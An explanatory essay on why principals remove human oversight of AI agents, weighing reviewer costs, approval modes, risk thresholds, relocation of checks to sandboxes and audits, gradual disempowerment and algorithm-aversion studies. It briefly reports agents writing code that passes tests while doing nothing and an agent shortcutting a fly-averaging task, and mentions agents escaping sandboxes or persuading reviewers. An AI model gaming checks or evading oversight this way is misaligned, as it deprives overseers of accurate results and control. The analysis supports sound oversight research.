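# Why decision-makers remove human oversight of AI, and what follows

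## Who decides on human oversight, and how it is removed

Human oversight of an automated system means a person watches what the system does and can approve, correct or stop it. For example, bank staff investigate payments flagged by monitoring software, and engineers approve commands before a coding program runs them. Oversight takes time and money, and reviewers miss things, so any organisation that runs such a system has to decide whether to keep paying reviewers.

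The decision about human oversight matters more with AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks with many steps. A reader can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent takes actions itself. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists silently deleted files, unauthorised payments and published private data among the possible results.

### The three parties

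A company might use a coding agent that writes and runs software on an engineer's computer. Before running each command, the agent shows it to the engineer and waits for them to approve or refuse it. The company is the principal, meaning the person or organisation that owns a decision and chooses who or what carries it out and who checks it. The agent is the system. The engineer is the reviewer, the human who checks, approves, corrects or stops what the system does.

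*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) starts from Jensen and Meckling's 1976 economic account of delegation, in which a "principal" hands some authority to a delegate and then pays for monitoring, for constraints on the delegate, and for whatever still goes wrong. Darapaneni and colleagues treat an AI agent as having no interests of its own, so it does not shirk as an employee might. Its actions still drift from the principal's wishes, because nobody can specify an objective completely. An agent told to resolve tickets quickly, for example, may close them unresolved. The agent also takes in material that the principal never sees, and the principal sees its results but not the steps that led to them. Incentive pay cannot fix these problems, so the principal has to rely on review and built-in limits.

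Several people usually share the principal's role. For example, the AI developer Anthropic ships its coding agent, Claude Code, with a starting mode that determines which actions need approval. A company's administrators can block the more permissive modes for everyone. If they haven't, the engineer can change modes with a keystroke. The engineer is then both principal and reviewer, and decides how closely to check the agent's work while also wanting the task finished.

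*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that an agent's autonomy is a design decision separate from its capability, since a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. It describes five roles for the user, from most to least control: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer, who has only an emergency off-switch.

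### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, a human must approve each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a human watches and can step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the first human to a gate and the second to a switch. In practice, the difference shows when the human does nothing. If an engineer is away, an agent that needs approval waits, while an agent that only allows thirty seconds for a veto runs the command. Baum and Laux hold that the two arrangements differ in kind, although an older scale of automation puts them on adjacent levels.

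The same engineer can be in the loop for deployments and on the loop for file edits. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of agent workflows and found that 36% had a human approval step, mostly where an action was destructive, touched live systems, spent money or reached outside parties. Interviewees in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) widely expected to start in the loop and be on the loop later. One, speaking of the energy industry, wanted to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew.

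Baum and Laux's definition of "in the loop" depends on the human's position, not on how attentive they are, so a mandatory sign-off counts no matter how routine it has become.

### Five ways to remove oversight

Removal of oversight is any choice by a principal that ends a human check or makes it ineffective. The most direct way is to eliminate the reviewer's job. StrongDM, a company that sells access-management and security software, set up an AI team in July 2025 whose rules include "Code must not be reviewed by humans". *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that ordinary tests could not replace the reviewers, because the agents learned to write code that passed the tests but did nothing useful. The team therefore wrote scenarios of how a customer would use the product, often stored them outside the codebase, and had an AI model estimate what fraction of runs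 would satisfy the user. The team runs thousands of these scenarios an hour against copies of services such as Slack and Jira.

Changing a default attracts less notice. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the engineer approves most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions instead, and the engineer no longer gets routine approval prompts. Early versions started in Manual mode, but current ones start in auto mode for ordinary terminal and code-editor sessions. An engineer who had never picked a mode therefore moved from in the loop to on the loop through a software update and a one-time notice. Anthropic warns against treating auto mode as a replacement for review on sensitive operations.

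Engineers can also remove human approval by writing broad permission rules. When Claude Code asks to run a test command, the engineer can approve it and choose not to be asked again. Anthropic explains that the saved rule covers later sessions anywhere in the same project. A wildcard can make a rule much broader. `git log *` lets the agent read a project's history, while `git *` lets it run every command of git, the program that stores that history. `devbox run *` is broader than it looks because it permits whatever follows those two words, including a command to delete the folder. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) includes a settings file that allows all shell commands without approval, except for a short list of prohibited ones. The file also turns on a sandbox, which restricts what a command can reach, so the researchers still had some protection without the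 approvals.

Many systems score each action for risk and send only those above a threshold to a human reviewer. Raising the threshold keeps the reviewer in place but reduces the number of actions they see. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built such a system for a coding agent and tested it on 125 hand-labelled actions, most of them deliberately hard. It sent 88% of the harmless actions to a human when the threshold was 10 on a 100-point scale, and 26% when it was 35.

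From 2009 to 2014, U.S. Bank capped the number of alerts from its money-laundering monitoring "based on staffing levels and resources", according to the US Department of Justice, whose account the bank's parent accepted. Staff size therefore determined how many suspicious payments anyone would review. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime agency, faulted the bank for capping alerts instead of addressing apparent risks.

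Finally, a principal can keep the reviewer and send them every case, but leave no time to examine them. Former doctors at the health insurer Cigna told ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, that the company used a review system called PXDX to reject claims quickly. A lawsuit reported by the Associated Press (2023) alleges that Cigna rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, with doctors signing off on huge batches and spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each review. At that pace, 300,000 reviews would take about 100 hours in total. Cigna said it was "incorrect" that doctors rejected claims without examining them.

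Outsiders can find out about an abolished post, a new default or a broad rule fairly easily. The vendor documents the default, and an auditor can quickly read the rule in a settings file. A raised threshold or a rushed reviewer is harder to detect because the post still exists, the procedure still requires a human, and the form is still signed. By Baum and Laux's definition, the doctor who signs a batch unread is in the loop as long as no denial can go out without the signature.

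Records of the reviewer's work do not help much either, because cases below the threshold never enter the queue. When nearly all requests are harmless, approval rates do not distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones, since both approve nearly everything. The threshold, the number of cases per person and the seconds spent on each would reveal the problem, but those figures stay inside the organisation. At U.S. Bank, the people who objected had inside access. FinCEN records that two subordinates told a bank official the caps made the system inadequate, and that the bank's federal supervisor warned about the caps several times. In Cigna's case, former employees talked and an internal spreadsheet reached reporters. A regulator could ask how many cases a threshold will send to humans. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that anyone who sets a threshold also write down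 this number, since a percentage alone does not define a policy.

### When a reviewer is worth keeping

Some reviewers should go. Whether a particular one should depends on what the person prevents and what the person costs, and a short rule puts the two side by side. Keep the reviewer if

p × d × L > (1 − p) × f × C + k

where p is the share of actions that are harmful, d the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches, L the loss from one harmful action, f the share of harmless actions that the reviewer wrongly blocks, C the cost of one such block, and k the cost of reviewing one action. The left side is the average loss prevented per action. The right side is the price of preventing it, in needless blocks and in time. If other safeguards screen the same actions, d should count only what they would have missed.

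As an example with invented numbers, suppose that one in 1,000 of the coding agent's commands is harmful and costs the company $2,000 if it runs. An engineer paid $90 an hour spends twenty seconds reviewing each command, which costs $0.50. The engineer also wrongly blocks 1% of harmless commands, and each of these blocks costs $10 in delay. Over 1,000 commands, the reviews cost $500 and the needless blocks cost about $100. If the engineer catches half of the harmful commands, review saves $1,000 on average, so the company should keep it. If the engineer catches only 20%, review saves $400 but still costs about $600, so the company should remove it. The break-even catch rate is about 30%.

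The formula above uses ingredients from older work. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, compared humans with machines by their misses, their false alarms, the costs of each and the prior probability of a failure. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) gives a simpler formula, in which an agent should hand a task to a human when its chance of being right falls below 1 − (cost of the human's labour ÷ cost of an error). If the labour costs $0.50 and an error costs $2,000, the threshold is 99.975%. The formula above reduces to this one if the human never errs, but the results in both versions of the example depend on human error.

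A reviewer's catch rate also falls with approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with approving many requests, nearly all of them harmless. In Turan's cost model, the reviewer is perfect up to some capacity and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a floor of 20%. Turan assumed this curve and did not fit it to real people. If the curve is right and the capacity is 25, reliability falls to 50% by the fiftieth request and 20% by the sixty-fifth. The engineer in the example would then be worth keeping only until about the sixtieth request, which is a reason to try sending fewer requests before concluding that the engineer is useless.

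The rule makes more sense applied to one class of action at a time than to the agent as a whole. If p is 0.001 and a test run can waste at most $20, a flawless reviewer is worth two cents per run. At the same p, if a command can destroy a $200,000 database, a reviewer who catches only one bad command in five is worth $40 per command. Approvals that cluster on destructive and financial steps fit this calculation.

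Two of the simplifications matter in practice. First, the rule treats each action as separate, but an agent that misreads one page may repeat the mistake until somebody notices. Darapaneni and colleagues add a term for errors that spread through unreviewed actions. In their conceptual model, when an unreviewed action does expected harm worth 80% of the cost of a review, the best policy is to review nothing if spread is ignored and about 92% of actions if it is included. They have not estimated the spread from any real deployment. Second, p depends on who decides what counts as harmful. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing different reviewers. It labelled 45 actions safe as a cautious reviewer and 87 safe as a pragmatic one.

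### What the rule leaves out

Organisations employ reviewers who approve everything, although by the rule they should not, because such a reviewer catches nothing and still costs k. This practice suggests that the reviewer's signature has some value to them that the formula omits.

Part of that value is responsibility, because a human who approves an action can answer for it. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) asks who would be liable if StrongDM's security software failed because of an error no human saw: the engineers who designed the process, the maker of the AI model, or the company that sold the product. Existing law is based on the assumption that somebody looked. But keeping a reviewer can also misplace blame. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) repeats a warning about a "moral crumple zone", in which the human nearest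 to the system is blamed for failures they never had the power to prevent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* has a sensible rule that a named reviewer must have the authority to stop an action before being held accountable for it.

The formula also doesn't specify whose loss L measures. Suppose that half of the $2,000 in the example falls on customers. A company that counts only its own half values the better reviewer at $0.50, which is less than the $0.60 cost. It then follows the rule correctly by removing the check, but this leaves customers worse off and removes something worth $1.00 to the company and its customers together.

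People affected by a decision may have claims that do not depend on cost calculations. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay may want a doctor to have read the file, and can be wronged if none did, even if the refusal was medically correct. The law requires human review of some decisions whatever the cost, so Darapaneni and colleagues set the unreviewed share of those decisions to zero before optimising.

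Legitimacy, meaning whether people accept an institution's way of deciding a matter, is harder to count for or against human review. A human check can earn that acceptance, but it can also lead people to accept a system that does not deserve it. Kandikatla and Radeljić quote Green's objection that oversight policies legitimise governments' use of faulty algorithms without fixing them. If Green is right, a reviewer with a catch rate near zero does harm beyond the wasted k, because having a reviewer makes a bad system easier to keep.

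## Four views of why humans are kept or removed

A reviewer is worth keeping if the harm prevented, p × d × L, exceeds the cost of needless blocks and the reviewer's time, (1 − p) × f × C + k. Two principals can accept this rule and still disagree about a reviewer because they put different numbers into it.

Most arguments about whether to keep or remove humans focus on one part of this sum, and they fall into four views. The accuracy view is that human reviewers often make decisions worse and should be removed when they do. The reluctance view is that people distrust algorithms and keep humans in place too long. The erosion view is that cost, fatigue and rivalry lead decision-makers to remove too much oversight. The relocation view is that oversight moves from approving individual decisions to limiting the system, monitoring it and reviewing its results. The views overlap, and some writers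 hold two of them.

### The accuracy view

The accuracy view began in psychology. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a parolee would reoffend. A clinician could study the case and form a judgement, or a formula could combine a few recorded facts in the same way every time. Meehl concluded that the formula usually did at least as well. In 1979 another psychologist, Robyn Dawes, argued that even crude formulas that gave every factor the same weight could beat experts. He thought experts were good at picking the factors that matter but bad at combining them.

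This alone is no reason to remove a reviewer, since a human who checks a formula's answers might do better than the formula by itself. Holders of the accuracy view reply that the reviewer chooses which answers to override using the same judgement that proved less accurate than the formula. Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 900 right. A reviewer corrects 30 of the 100 wrong ones but also overturns 45 of the 900 right ones. The company now has 15 more errors than it would have without a reviewer. If a wrong override does as much harm as an uncorrected error, the company should remove this reviewer even if the reviewer is unpaid.

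The argument therefore depends on d and f, the shares of harmful and harmless actions that the reviewer blocks. If both kinds of error are equally bad and we ignore the reviewer's time, the rule reduces to d ÷ f > (1 − p) ÷ p. When the algorithm is right 90% of the time, the reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to block a wrong decision as a right one. When it is right 99% of the time, the reviewer has to be more than 99 times as likely. A reviewer who improves results with a mediocre algorithm can therefore worsen them with a good one, even if the reviewer's own performance stays the same.

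The result changes when one kind of error does more harm than the other. In the earlier coding agent example, a harmful command costs $2,000 and a needless block only $10, so the engineer needs a ratio of about 5. An engineer who catches half of the harmful commands and blocks 1% of the harmless ones has a ratio of 50. That judgement is good enough to justify review, though the engineer's time may still make it too expensive. The accuracy view is strongest for decisions such as bail, where jailing someone who would have come back to court is also a serious harm. It is much weaker where a block wastes a few minutes and a missed error destroys a database.

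Meehl allowed for one kind of justified override. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, as he does every week, but an observer who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, give a workplace example in which software picks employees for promotion without any data on who can work with the existing managers. Holders of the accuracy view accept that such exceptions exist but doubt that reviewers can tell real ones from imagined ones. Sunstein and Gaffe cite research on bail decisions in which the best tenth of judges beat the algorithm, but ask whether anyone could identify those judges in time to let them overrule it.

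The last premise is moral. Sunstein and Gaffe argue that leaving a human in charge when the human is the weaker judge may mean more deaths from heart disease, or more crime, more imprisonment or both, even though principals usually think of it as the cautious option. They repeat the phrase "tragedy of algorithm aversion" to describe cases when people resist algorithms most where the stakes are highest. These harms attract less attention than a machine's mistakes because people rarely trace a missed diagnosis to a hospital's decision not to use software.

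If thousands of lives depended on a chess game, it would be reckless to play without consulting a computer, and a strong human player would be there mainly to notice a malfunction. If AI systems become that much better than people at other decisions, a public body that ignored their advice would look similarly negligent. Humans might still reserve some choices for themselves, such as what to value or whom to marry. They would probably hand over decisions about unprecedented situations last, because without feedback from earlier cases nobody can show that AI would do better than people.

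### The reluctance view

The accuracy view is about what principals should do, while the reluctance view is about what they actually do. According to the reluctance view, people hold algorithms to a standard they do not apply to humans, so they usually delegate too little. Someone could accept either claim without the other. If reviewers make decisions worse but companies are already removing them, the accuracy view is right and the reluctance view is wrong.

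The reluctance view depends on a narrow definition of "algorithm aversion." Sunstein and Gaffe note that writers use the term for preferring a human when the algorithm is better, when nobody knows which is better, and even when the human is better. Only a preference for a human over an algorithm that performs at least as well supports the reluctance view, because only then has the person given up accuracy without gaining anything, except perhaps some benefit other than accuracy.

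Sunstein and Gaffe collect the causes of aversion from earlier research. Several of these causes amount to misjudging a particular term of the decision rule. People forgive a human's mistake more readily than a machine's. Patients go back to a doctor after a misdiagnosis but may drop an algorithm after one piece of bad advice, because they set p, the share of harmful actions, too high after a single failure. Experts with decades of practice may refuse to believe that software could match them, partly because believing it would make their own skill seem less special, and so they overrate d and underrate f.

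Other causes are harder to call mistakes. Many people feel that a person should decide who goes to jail or how to treat a critically ill patient, whatever the error rates. They may count the same loss as larger when a machine causes it, which raises L, or they may care about something the rule leaves out. Some people want to choose for themselves. A retiree who picks shares by hand, knowing an automated adviser would probably earn more, gives up money for the experience of being in charge. Sunstein and Gaffe accept that this kind of aversion can be reasonable.

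People who hold this view conclude that humans stay in place after they have stopped being useful, and stay longest where decisions are most serious. That pattern alone would not prove the view, because a principal with no aversion who followed the decision rule exactly would also keep more reviewers where L is large. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need to measure whether reviewers in serious cases catch any errors.

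Sunstein and Gaffe recommend publishing the algorithm's track record, explaining how it works and making it the default. Explaining it may partly backfire, because people who understand a system use it more but also feel more entitled to overrule it. The views differ sharply on defaults. Someone who thinks the usual error is excessive caution would see a change like Anthropic's new starting mode for Claude Code as a good way to get people past a prejudice, while someone worried about the erosion of oversight would see it as a loss that most engineers never chose.

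The reluctance view is weaker as an account of companies, because most of its psychology concerns individuals choosing between sources of advice. Companies have budgets, and the manager who decides whether to pay reviewers may never see the cases. Sunstein and Gaffe also point to research in which people showed less aversion to algorithms in decisions with real consequences than in hypothetical ones. Some of the causes of aversion they list can also make people more willing to use algorithms. People who dislike making decisions may be glad to hand them over, and a nervous employee may follow the algorithm to avoid blame.

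### The erosion view

The erosion view starts from the premise that people buy agents to save work. An agent that stops to ask before each command saves less, so its owner gains by letting it carry on. Suppose an agent needs ten minutes to run 200 commands and an engineer needs twenty seconds to check each one. The checking takes about 67 minutes. If the next version of the agent runs the same commands in five minutes, the checking still takes 67, and the engineer accounts for nearly all of the delay. In the rule, k covers both the engineer's wage and the wait, and it matters more as the agent gets faster.

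The next premise, from Mitchell and colleagues, is that "oversight degrades the overseer." They argue that people who supervise capable systems for long stretches lose attention, and eventually some of the skill that supervision requires. An agent's user has to pursue a goal, follow a fast and wordy stream of plans and tool calls, and judge each request as an expert would, all at once. People under this load fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting a plan because it reads well. Reviewing therefore lowers the reviewer's catch rate, d.

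Mitchell and colleagues add a potential feedback loop through training. Developers can use users' approvals as a sign that an agent did well. But a tired reviewer approves whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, so training on those approvals favours agents that produce confident, skimmable summaries, which make careful review even harder. This can happen even if no developer wants inattentive users, as long as approval no longer tracks what developers meant to measure, which is correct action that somebody has examined.

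One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan already running. They do not think the decline is inevitable, and propose rotating reviewers, enforcing breaks, planting errors to see whether anyone catches them, and separating reviewers from those who benefit when the work goes through. All of these measures raise k, however, so a principal who compares only this month's costs and benefits has a reason to skip them.

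The principal can then follow the decision rule correctly at every step, remove the reviewer, and still end up with a bad outcome. The principal overloads a reviewer, sees that the reviewer now catches little, and concludes that the reviewer is not worth the money. The rule treats d as fixed, but on the erosion view d depends largely on the principal's earlier choices.

The last premise is rivalry. In 2024 the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, with several co-authors, warned that companies, governments and militaries might have to "cut back on expensive human verification of AI decisions" or lose to competitors. The journalist Timothy B. Lee quotes the warning to dispute it in Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*. The pressure Bengio and Hinton describe applies even to careful principals. Each may prefer that everyone keep reviewers,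 but the only company to keep them would pay their full cost and lose customers to the others. For that company, k includes the business it expects to lose.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the erosion argument from single companies to whole societies. It argues that humanity could lose control of its future through many separate decisions to let AI do what people used to do, without the sudden takeover or deliberate misuse that most accounts of AI catastrophe involve.

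The argument has six steps. Economies, states and cultures currently serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to. People keep these systems responsive through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and, less visibly, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought. If AI takes over both, people lose some of each kind of influence. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively. Problems in one system spread to others. Eventually, people may be unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps even unable to secure what they need to live.

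The argument depends mostly on its second step, which Kulveit and colleagues illustrate with coffee. A person in a rich country can reliably buy a cup because thousands of strangers grow, ship and brew it for their own benefit. The drinker can pay them mainly because somebody needs the drinker's work. If AI does that work more cheaply, money no longer goes mainly to workers, and businesses have less reason to provide what workers want. Similarly, a state that lives on taxes from AI profits needs its citizens less, and so has less incentive to represent them.

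Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind those that hand substantial control to AI, possibly until they cannot compete at all. Their second claim, which concerns both k and d, is that close oversight probably would not preserve human influence, because AI work may be too fast, large and complex for people to follow.

Kulveit and colleagues also identify a loss that companies leave out of their calculations. Every person who can refuse a loan, a shipment or a dismissal makes the economy slightly more responsive to what people want. A company that removes one such person loses almost nothing, because the damage is spread across everybody and becomes noticeable only after many companies have done the same. Pollution works the same way, and countries usually deal with it by law. Kulveit and colleagues expect the law to be hard to use here, because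 companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on influencing politics and public opinion.

The decline might be hard to notice. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative disempowerment" in which people stay rich through investments or state payments while AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions. They also describe an "absolute disempowerment" in which people struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities even though the economy is booming by the usual measures.

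Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario contains only forces that speed the process up. People in it slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although in the past they have organised against technologies and redirected them. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door but people still decide whether to walk through it. The expectation of being replaced could itself set off political conflict well before AI can replace anyone, and Jedlička calls this a "social singularity".

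Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer "not necessarily". The two sides therefore disagree about how strong the resistance would be, which neither has measured. Jedlička's appeal to expectations can also support the erosion view. Companies can drop human review because each expects its rivals to do so soon, just as a bank can fail because its customers expect it to.

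### The relocation view

Claude Code kept asking Lee for permission to run commands that Lee often did not understand, and Lee soon gave it blanket permission for many of them. This is the kind of experience that worries Bengio and Hinton, but Understanding AI concludes from it that step-by-step approval was a poor safeguard to begin with and that better ones were already in place. Claude Code could reach only the folder it was working in. Other coding agents each run in a separate virtual machine, where a bad command does little damage.

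*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that requiring human approval of every action is an extreme form of oversight that removes most of the benefit of automation. Either the human becomes a rubber stamp or a less safe competitor wins. Holders of the erosion view would agree. The essay then lists alternatives to approvals: audits before and after deployment, monitoring that alerts a human to unexpected behaviour, circuit breakers that halt a system at a set threshold, and designs that make actions reversible.

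These safeguards lower L, because an action that can be undone or runs in a sandbox does less damage when it goes wrong. They also lower the part of d that counts, the marginal catch rate, which is the share of harmful actions that only the reviewer stops. Suppose the engineer in the earlier example would catch half of the harmful commands, but automated checks stop four-fifths of those anyway. The marginal catch rate is then 10%, so over 1,000 commands, approvals save $200 and cost about $600.

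Reviewing results also reduces k. Checking 200 commands at $0.50 each costs $100, while one fifteen-minute review of the finished work costs $22.50. Understanding AI describes this as an old routine in which somebody writes a proposal and others review it before anyone carries it out. Software teams, hospitals and factory builders all work this way. Agents may also be easier to restrict than employees. An employee needs access to many things over a week, but a company can make a fresh copy of an agent for each task and give it only what that task requires.

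The argument from competition is also an objection to the relocation view. Lee observes that banks, drug companies and aircraft makers could already work faster with less review, but keep it because a serious mistake would cost them more than the speed is worth. Review also takes little of the total time when the work is slow. If an agent designs a factory in five minutes and the building takes two years, a month spent reviewing the plans hardly matters. Review may also improve the plans, a benefit the decision rule doesn't count. For example, a chief executive who sees a blueprint may remember a requirement that was missing from the instructions.

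The argument from slow work fits factories better than software, where a company can release a change minutes after an agent writes it. The company can release the change to 1% of users first, but that is again a choice, and it delays the full release. Lee concedes that a video game startup might skip formal code review.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 study based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh also reject approval by a human in the loop as an adequate safeguard, but they have much less confidence in the substitutes. They argue that nobody can intervene usefully without first knowing what the system can do, seeing what it is doing and having some control over it. Developers tend to supply the means of intervention, such as a pause button, because these are easier to build than a readable account of the agent's work.

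Passi and Singh find a weakness in each place oversight might move to. Setting limits and instructions in advance requires the user to foresee what will go wrong, and a user who spells out every detail has already done much of the work. Live monitoring requires people to follow events faster than they can read. People who review results can approve work that was done wrongly. One agent in the laboratory was supposed to average the movements of a group of fruit flies, but it used a single fly to represent them all, and its result happened to fall within the permitted error. Passi and Singh conclude that the companies that build and deploy agents have to make oversight possible by keeping usable records and giving named people the time and authority to stop an agent.

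The view also depends on how capable agents become. A reader commenting on Lee's essay points out that a sandbox works only if the agent cannot break out of it, and that reviewing proposals works only if the agent cannot talk the reviewers into approving bad ones. Lee does not believe in superintelligence, so Lee's answer is partly a forecast. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay likewise predicts that AI will not greatly outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. They hold that human and organisational change will still determine how quickly AI affects society. If they are right, institutions have some time to build the new checks, though they also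 say those institutions need serious reform.

Erosion and relocation can look identical from outside because a human stops approving actions in both cases, but they differ in what the principal does next. StrongDM at least attempts relocation with its test scenarios, while U.S. Bank's cap on alerts was erosion because it left payments unexamined.

### Where the four views disagree

Evidence could settle much of this, because the views imply different answers to seven questions of fact.

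1. When do people prefer an algorithm to a human? The reluctance view requires a widespread preference for humans even where the algorithm is known to be as good. If people often show algorithm appreciation, giving an algorithm's judgement more weight than the same judgement from a human, then distrust cannot be the main reason that reviewers stay.

2. How do people react when a system or a reviewer fails? Only the reluctance view predicts a lasting double standard, in which an algorithm loses its place after an error that a human would survive. That would be overcorrection, a larger change of trust than the failure justifies as evidence. Holders of the erosion view expect any tightening to fade as work piles up. On the relocation view, a sensible principal responds with a narrower permission or a new test and does not bring back approval of every step.

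3. Do human reviewers improve an algorithm's decisions? The accuracy view stands alone in predicting that a rested, trained reviewer with enough time will often still make them worse. Holders of the erosion view blame poor results on overload, and Passi and Singh blame them on missing information and control, so both would expect the same reviewer to do better under better conditions.

4. What do users of AI agents do with approval requests? On the erosion view they approve nearly everything and then switch the requests off, for dangerous actions as well as trivial ones. The relocation view implies more discrimination, with users dropping routine approvals but continuing to interrupt, inspect results and guard the steps that nobody can undo. Users who were merely reluctant would leave the requests on for longer than the agent's record warrants.

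5. How do better agents and competition change the choice? The erosion view's distinctive prediction is that oversight falls fastest where rivalry is strongest, including in places where it still prevents more harm than it costs. Lee, Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies in high-stakes industries to keep review because failures are expensive. The accuracy view is indifferent to rivalry, but it does imply that reviewers should lose authority as algorithms improve.

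6. Do law, liability and public pressure keep humans in place? If they do, the gradual disempowerment argument lacks a step, as Jedlička suspects. Rules may also preserve the wrong thing. On the accuracy view, a legal duty to have a human decide can lock in the weaker judge, and on the relocation view it can produce signatures while doing nothing for limits and audits.

7. What happens after the reviewer is gone? The relocation view alone predicts that principals who drop approvals will put other safeguards in their place, and that harm will not rise as a result. The accuracy view predicts better decisions with no replacement at all, provided that the algorithm really was the better judge. On the erosion view harm builds up unseen, and a principal who wants the reviewer back may find that nobody still has the skill to do the job.

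## When people prefer an algorithm to a human

Experiments since 2019 have often found that people readily choose an algorithm's judgement over a stranger's. This counts against the reluctance view, which is true only if most people prefer a human even when they know an algorithm is as good. People are slower to give up their own judgement, however, and many still want a human when a decision depends on their personal circumstances.

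### The same advice under two labels

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) showed 202 people a photograph of a person and asked them to guess the person's weight. Everybody then received the same advice, 163 pounds, and could change their guess. Some read that 163 was the average guess of people in an earlier study, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from those guesses. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged the guesses. The real weight was 164 pounds, and an accurate final guess earned entry to a raffle for $10.

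The experiment measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and changes their guess to 153 has moved halfway to the advice, which is a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it fully. The average weight was 0.45 when people thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. The advice was the same number in both cases, so only the label can explain the difference.

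People also gave the algorithm's advice more weight than human advice when they forecast the chart positions of pop songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted how much a stranger would like a potential date (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues described the dating task to 119 researchers, many of whom they reached through a professional society for the study of judgement, and offered a bonus for predicting the result accurately. On average, the researchers wrongly expected people to give human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's.

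The result probably reflects expected accuracy more than fondness for machines. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets and found that people move 32% of the way towards advice when the adviser's description suggests low quality, 37% when it is neutral and 48% when it suggests high quality. By that standard, people in the weight-guessing experiment treated "an algorithm" as a good adviser and a group of earlier participants as a poor one, although they had no track record for either. Once people have seen an algorithm make mistakes, its advantage can disappear.

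People can favour algorithms and still use them too little. In a further experiment by Logg and colleagues, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, while the algorithm drew on the estimates of 314 people. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have moved their own estimates halfway towards the person's and all the way towards the algorithm's. They moved them 24% and 34% of the way, respectively. The reluctance view could therefore be right that people delegate too little, even if it is wrong that they distrust algorithms.

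### Giving up one's own judgement

Most of these experiments compared an algorithm with a stranger. To test whether people also prefer an algorithm to their own judgment, Logg and colleagues asked 403 people to estimate how a US state ranked by number of airline passengers, with a bonus for accuracy. Before estimating, each person chose whose answer would determine the bonus. When the alternative was another participant's answer, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own.

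The two groups had about the same confidence in the algorithm, but people trusted themselves more than they trusted another participant. Some of what looks like distrust of algorithms is therefore overconfidence, which would also lead people to reject a colleague's advice.

Experience can make people less willing to use advice, and their forecasts less accurate. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions to 301 members of the public and 70 US national security professionals, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a certain date. The professionals gave little weight to advice whether it was labelled as coming from an algorithm or from people, so their response to the algorithm doesn't show a particular dislike of software. As a result of discounting the advice, they made less accurate forecasts than the public when both groups had the algorithm's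 advice.

### Capability and personal treatment

Guessing weights and ranking states are impersonal tasks with a right answer. Qin, Lu and colleagues (2025) covered a wider range of tasks in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, which pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI only when they both see it as more capable than humans at the task and think the task does not require personal treatment. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for tasks such as detecting fraud and sorting large datasets, but resist it for tasks such as therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

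Cohen's d measures the size of each preference as the average reaction to AI minus the average reaction to a human, divided by the standard deviation. A positive value favours AI. Where both conditions held, d was 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). Otherwise it was −0.50 (−0.63 to −0.37). If reactions follow a bell curve, a randomly picked rating of the AI would be higher than a randomly picked rating of the human about 58% of the time in the first case, and lower about 64% of the time in the second.

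A supplement by Qin and colleagues separates the tasks into four groups. The table shows their figures after they removed eight outliers. The last column is the range that should contain the true effect in about eight out of ten similar new studies.

| AI seen as more capable? | Personal treatment seen as necessary? | Average preference for AI (d) | 80% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
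| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
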